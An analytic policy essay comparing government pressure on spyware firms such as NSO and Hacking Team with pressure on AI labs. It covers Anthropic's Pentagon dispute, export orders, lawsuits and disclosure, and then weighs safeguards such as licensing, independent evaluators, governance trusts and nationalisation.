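Governments have given approvals in both industries without explaining them. Israel never publicly explained why it restored the Saudi licence, and the US administration has not said what requirements GPT-5.6 had to meet before its wide release. Refusals and punishments leave more of a record. The Commerce Department published its grounds for listing NSO, and Anthropic's lawsuit revealed the Pentagon's four-page risk memo. A firm that gets approval has no reason to sue, so the public may learn least about decisions that favour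 firms.

Secrecy can also suit both the firm and the state. NSO could tell an American court that it was obeying Israeli law, while Israel kept its own dealings with NSO out of the case. The labs and the NSA likewise kept their talks about cryptography private for months. But Anthropic announced the June export order on the day it arrived, and could hardly have kept it secret when hundreds of millions of users were locked out. Customers don't notice when a lab stops a research project or shelves an unreleased model, so the spyware cases are probably a better guide to state pressure before a model's release than after it.

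Paragon and G42 changed their behaviour to gain access to an American market or American chips. For American labs, the reward is usually permission to sell what they have already built. Four days after the June order, Fortune (2026) quoted a warning that OpenAI might hesitate to ship its next model because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. Ten days later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had a strong commercial reason to agree, though the request may also have been justified on security grounds.

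The Stimson Center also warns that officials can use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies they consider uncooperative. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because officials would cite the same security risks in their letter to the company whatever the motive.

### Mass markets and government contracts

NSO had few customers and depended on each of them. It charged up to $6.8 million for a year's use of its WhatsApp-based tools and earned at least $31 million in 2019, according to a court filing quoted by The Record. The CIA and the FBI together paid it $7.6 million, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel’s NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million*.

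NSO's finances later became precarious. *Seven things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* reports that in 2024 NSO lost $12 million and had $5.1 million in the bank, while its affiliate Q Cyber had another $3.2 million. By the trial in 2025, NSO was spending around $10 million a month. If it still had about as much cash then, it could not have lasted a month without new payments, and one delayed export licence might have been an emergency. But NSO had a motive to look poor, since a jury was deciding how much it should pay. The Record's *NSO appeals WhatsApp decision, says it can’t pay $168 million* reports that NSO later said it could not afford the damages.

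Anthropic's position is very different. In February, Fortune (2026) compared the company's two-year, $200 million Pentagon agreement with its expected 2026 revenue of at least $18 billion and concluded that the loss did not hurt it badly. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the company's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at about $81 billion. The Pentagon would have paid at most $100 million a year, about 0.12% of that.

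No other customer has much leverage over the company either. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that none accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But the five largest together made up about a quarter, so a government that scared off a few big buyers would still do real damage.

Anthropic has said it fears this, first in court and then in its prospectus for investors. In the prospectus, it warned of "material revenue losses" from the February measures and said something like the June order could happen again, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But companies have reason to emphasize harm in lawsuits and prospectuses, and Anthropic's sales kept growing. Quartz found that the number of clients spending at least $1 million a year had more than doubled since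 February.

A mass market also lets the public take sides. Quartz cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295 percent in a day when OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, while Claude downloads rose 51 percent over the same weekend. Daily percentages can look large even when few people are involved, and Quartz attributes most of Anthropic's growth to businesses. Still, a spyware maker has no public that could reward it for turning a government down.

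Large markets protect a lab against the loss of a government contract, but they also make an export order like the one in June more powerful, because it can cut off many customers at once.

### What a lawsuit can do

Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because Congress had allowed for it in the 2018 Act. The Act gives an excluded supplier 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit for a review, as that court explains. An Israeli spyware maker, by contrast, appeals to the ministry that refused it.

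Anthropic also had an unusual number of supporters. Fifteen outside briefs supported it in the D.C. Circuit, including one from 149 former judges, and one other brief supported the Pentagon. A spyware maker would probably not get support from so many former judges.

Anthropic lost anyway, and the Pentagon did not wait for the outcome. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest that month. A victory before the full court might clear the company's name without winning back the Pentagon's business. In the meantime, the panel's ruling still applies to other suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens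 what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

The right to sue also helps little against informal requests like those over GPT-5.6 and cryptography. Constantin adds that a European lab refusing a military use could rely only on its contract, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

### Needing the models

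Governments need the labs' models, as they needed spyware. The NSA used Anthropic's Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. But Anthropic may have had less leverage over its government than Hacking Team, a company of 40 people in Milan, had over Italy's. Hacking Team was the main supplier to Italian law enforcement, which helps explain why the security services rescued it, whereas the Pentagon could get a frontier model from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

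A government that depends on one lab may also become less willing to accept a refusal. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that a military that relies on frontier models will demand assured access and the right to override the supplier. According to Constantin, a presidential memo issued in June forbids vendors to disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. Soldiers need software that keeps working, but under this rule a lab with doubts about military uses has to settle them before it signs a contract, since it may not be free to act on them later.

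### Data centres and the companies that run them

A frontier AI lab would find it harder to move abroad than a spyware firm, which can open a subsidiary in Cyprus with a few lawyers and a bank account. An engineer could carry a copy of a model's weights abroad, but the lab could not serve its customers without computing infrastructure. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, and EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. Some of that capacity may already be outside the United States, but the chips would probably still be American, and G42's experience suggests that this gives Washington considerable influence.

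AI labs also depend on cloud providers, whose large data centres they use to train and run their models. The Cairo Review article suggests that this may make the providers "quasi-regulators" of AI. Amazon is one such provider, and a report by its researchers set off the June order. There is no evidence that officials have asked a cloud provider to cut off a lab, but doing so would be an obvious way to apply pressure.

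### Controls on named countries and companies

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (July 2026) draws a different lesson from spyware. It argues that a government that restricts named countries and companies will always be behind, because companies can restructure faster than officials can update a list.

The article's main example comes from the Financial Times, which reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to China's army. That list restricts what the Pentagon buys, and export law did not stop the labs from serving the subsidiaries. The article's spyware example is QuaDream, which used a company outside Israel.

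Distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers, creates a similar problem. Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude to do this. OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba over similar suspicions. In each case the lab did not know for certain who was using its model.

The Atlantic Council recommends regulating the whole market, including resellers and investors, and requiring companies to disclose who ultimately owns them. It also recommends that officials track key people from restricted firms who move to new ones, screen American investment in offensive AI abroad, and persuade allies to adopt matching rules.

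The argument about subsidiaries is persuasive, but the parallel with spyware is looser than it looks. Spyware sellers moved to escape their own government's controls, whereas in the AI examples the sellers stayed where they were and the buyers evaded the controls. Ownership records would help against a subsidiary in Singapore, but much less against thousands of accounts opened under false names.

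The article is also about stopping evasion by buyers. It does not discuss whether a lab can stand up to its own government, but its remedies would affect this. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities in June, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. The order would then have hurt the company less, but it would also have been easier for the government to issue, since fewer American voters and businesses would have complained. Under these remedies, labs would also hold detailed customer records, which security agencies would probably want to see.

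### Too much state control, or too little?

A serious objection to using spyware as a warning about state pressure is that most of its victims were harmed because governments controlled the trade too loosely. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* finds that 63 percent of the countries seen using commercial surveillance tools have no independent judiciary or other body able to restrain their use. It also reports that Russian state-backed hackers reused exploits that Intellexa and NSO had used earlier. On this view, a journalist in Riyadh or Belgrade would have been safer if host states had interfered with these companies much more.

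The objection is right about the trade as a whole. The Pall Mall code is voluntary. When Recorded Future studied it, fewer than half of its signatories used commercial surveillance tools, and even fewer were home to major vendors. Recorded Future expects the industry to split, with some vendors selling to countries that follow the code and others deliberately avoiding those countries. Making NSO more independent would not have helped any of its victims.

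But Israel already had control over NSO, and it reportedly used that control to please Saudi Arabia and avoid angering Russia. More power of the same kind would not necessarily have protected anyone. Israel lacked someone outside the government who could see why officials had approved a sale and overrule them if the reasons were bad. Amnesty tried to get a court to do this and failed.

State control is accountable when officials follow published rules and someone outside their chain of command can reverse their decisions. Without both conditions, a state can capture a firm and use it for purposes that officials never have to defend in public. A firm can also capture its regulator, as Hacking Team nearly did in 2014 when it got the police and intelligence services to press the ministry on its behalf.

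Both kinds of capture are possible in AI. The government is more likely to capture the labs for now, because they depend on Washington, but the industry has influence too, as the White House's late changes to its executive order suggest. Those changes may have been sensible, but without a public record of who asked for them and why, it is hard to tell whether they were concessions to lobbying.

Making labs completely independent of the government would not solve this either. The Stimson Center complains that restricted releases already let a few companies and agencies decide who can use powerful models. Customers have no more say when Anthropic withholds a model than when the Commerce Department does.

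### Which safeguards would have changed these cases?

A licensing law that required written reasons and allowed an appeal would probably have made the biggest difference to Fable 5. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches a law for a related problem, protecting models from theft and misuse. Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department that could inspect labs and test their defences. A lab that fell short could face a corrective plan, graduated penalties, publicity or suspension of its operations. Under a similar law for releases, officials might well have given Anthropic their test results and a deadline before cutting off its customers. OpenAI could also have asked for a formal decision on GPT-5.6.

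Mitch and colleagues expect such a law to provide the best security, but at the highest cost to companies. They also consider attaching the standards to federal contracts, which would burden companies less but cover only labs that want federal business. Under that option, a lab that gave up government work after a dispute like Anthropic's would face the least oversight.

Exceptions can undo a statute's protections, however. Israel has a detailed licensing law, yet a telephone call reportedly revived the Saudi licence. The 2018 Act normally requires notice before a designation, but Hegseth relied on its exception for urgent threats. A better law could make any emergency order lapse unless a judge extended it. Under a ten-day limit, for example, the government would have had to either defend the Fable 5 order in court or drop it about a week earlier than it did.

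Disclosing government requests would help most when the government has issued no order. Large internet companies already publish counts of government demands for user data, and AI labs could do the same for requests to delay a model, limit its customers or stop a line of research. They could leave out sensitive details or publish them later. In the case of the cryptography pause, outsiders could have learned months earlier from even a bare count that something had stopped. Disclosure would also help test the Axios claim that the administration has rejected several models.

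Securities law already requires companies to disclose some of this, as Anthropic's prospectus shows, but only what matters to investors, and a paused research project may cost too little to qualify. Voluntary disclosure would also fail where a company was under a binding secrecy order, such as the one that covered NSO's files. Congress would need to make the agencies publish their own totals, so that the public did not depend on companies that were afraid to speak or had been ordered not to.

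Outside evaluators are useful when a government and a company disagree about a fact. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was, and an independent tester with access to the model and the government's evidence might have settled that within days. Similarly, before the bureau used Pegasus on hundreds of people, Poland could have learned from an audit whether NSO was able to read its intercepts. An evaluator would have helped less in the Pentagon dispute. It could have measured whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but it could not have decided whether the military should be allowed to use Claude to analyse Americans' shopping records.

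Evaluators may not be fully independent. An evaluator that depends on the lab for pay and access may be reluctant to embarrass it, and one that needs a security clearance may be reluctant to contradict the agency that grants it. Paying evaluators from an industry-wide levy would reduce the first risk, and letting them publish at least a yes-or-no finding would reduce the second.

Limits on staff moves would have changed very little. Even today's stricter American rules would probably not have kept the Project Raven managers from working at DarkMatter, and no known AI case depended on a former official's loyalties. A long ban on hiring intelligence veterans would also deprive the labs of expertise they need. It makes more sense to keep these recruits out of decisions involving their old agency for their first year or two. The same should apply to officials who review a lab's models and then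 want to work there, since they could otherwise go easy on a future employer.

Company structure is the one safeguard that a lab can adopt without waiting for Congress. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its registration for a public share offering, describes an elaborate structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. A class of shares held mainly by Anthropic's business partners carries no votes except where the law requires them. The directors must also balance shareholders' profits against the company's stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly.

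This might have mattered for NSO, which passed to its lenders and then to investors who wanted to rebuild its American business. Nobody could buy control of Anthropic through the stock market. The structure would also make it hard for shareholders to remove a chief executive who gave up a government contract on principle. But there is no public evidence that the trust played any part in Amodei's refusal in February, when Anthropic was still a private company.

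The trust offers no protection against a lawful order, because directors can't vote to ignore the Commerce Department. It could also give security agencies a way to influence the company, since national security is one of the fields trustees are meant to know. That expertise is useful, and a trustee from the security world may well defend the company against former colleagues. Anthropic could reassure people by publishing when trustees recuse themselves from decisions involving an agency they used to work for.

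### Nationalisation

Some people want to go much further and put the labs under public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a few oligarchs should not hold what he calls a weapon of mass destruction while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. After readers took this as a call for a bailout, he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that he wanted the government to take the companies without rescuing their owners, and his main offer was "$20 and bus fare".

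The price is presumably a joke, but the cost of a takeover would be a real obstacle. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, and a company with Anthropic's sales would cost an enormous amount. The Cairo Review article adds that a takeover would raise liability, intellectual property and competition law problems that could take years to resolve.

Ackerman is right that nobody elected the people who run the labs. But he also worries that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, and public ownership could complete that process. A nationalised lab could hardly have refused the Pentagon's terms, and no lawsuit would have made the Pentagon's memo public. Much would depend on who ran the lab, since an independent public body with its own board might be able to refuse the military's demands, but a branch of the Defense Department could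 not.

Government custody is not automatically safer either. Recorded Future cites EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA allegedly developed. It leaked, and attackers then used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes central control of any kind. Thierer observes that every major technological revolution produces calls for the government to manage or own the new technology, always in the name of goals such as safety or jobs. This pattern is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle the matter, since governments tightly control nuclear material and few people think they were wrong to start.

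The Cairo Review article considers an outright seizure unlikely without a severe shock, such as a catastrophic cyberattack or a major military crisis. It expects what it calls soft nationalisation, in which the labs stay privately owned but the state gains more and more say over them. The government first sees what the labs are building, then attaches conditions to training and release, and then brings the labs into classified work. Much of this has already begun. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn even mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, which the article reads as contingency planning.

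On this account, China has less need to seize its labs because it can already steer them through procurement, computing power and administrative guidance. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who make the labs valuable. Researchers could also leave after a takeover in the United States, where a government lab might have to match private salaries and would probably want its staff to hold security clearances.

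President Trump has shown interest in something in between, a public stake in leading labs like the one the government took in the chipmaker Intel. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks this as hypocrisy from politicians who used to call their opponents socialists. Even if the charge is fair, a stake could be a reasonable way to share the profits of AI with the public. It would give the government little formal control over Anthropic, where the founders and the trust hold most of the voting power. But the officials who decide when a lab may release a model would then work for one of the lab's shareholders, and the government could make money by delaying a rival's model.
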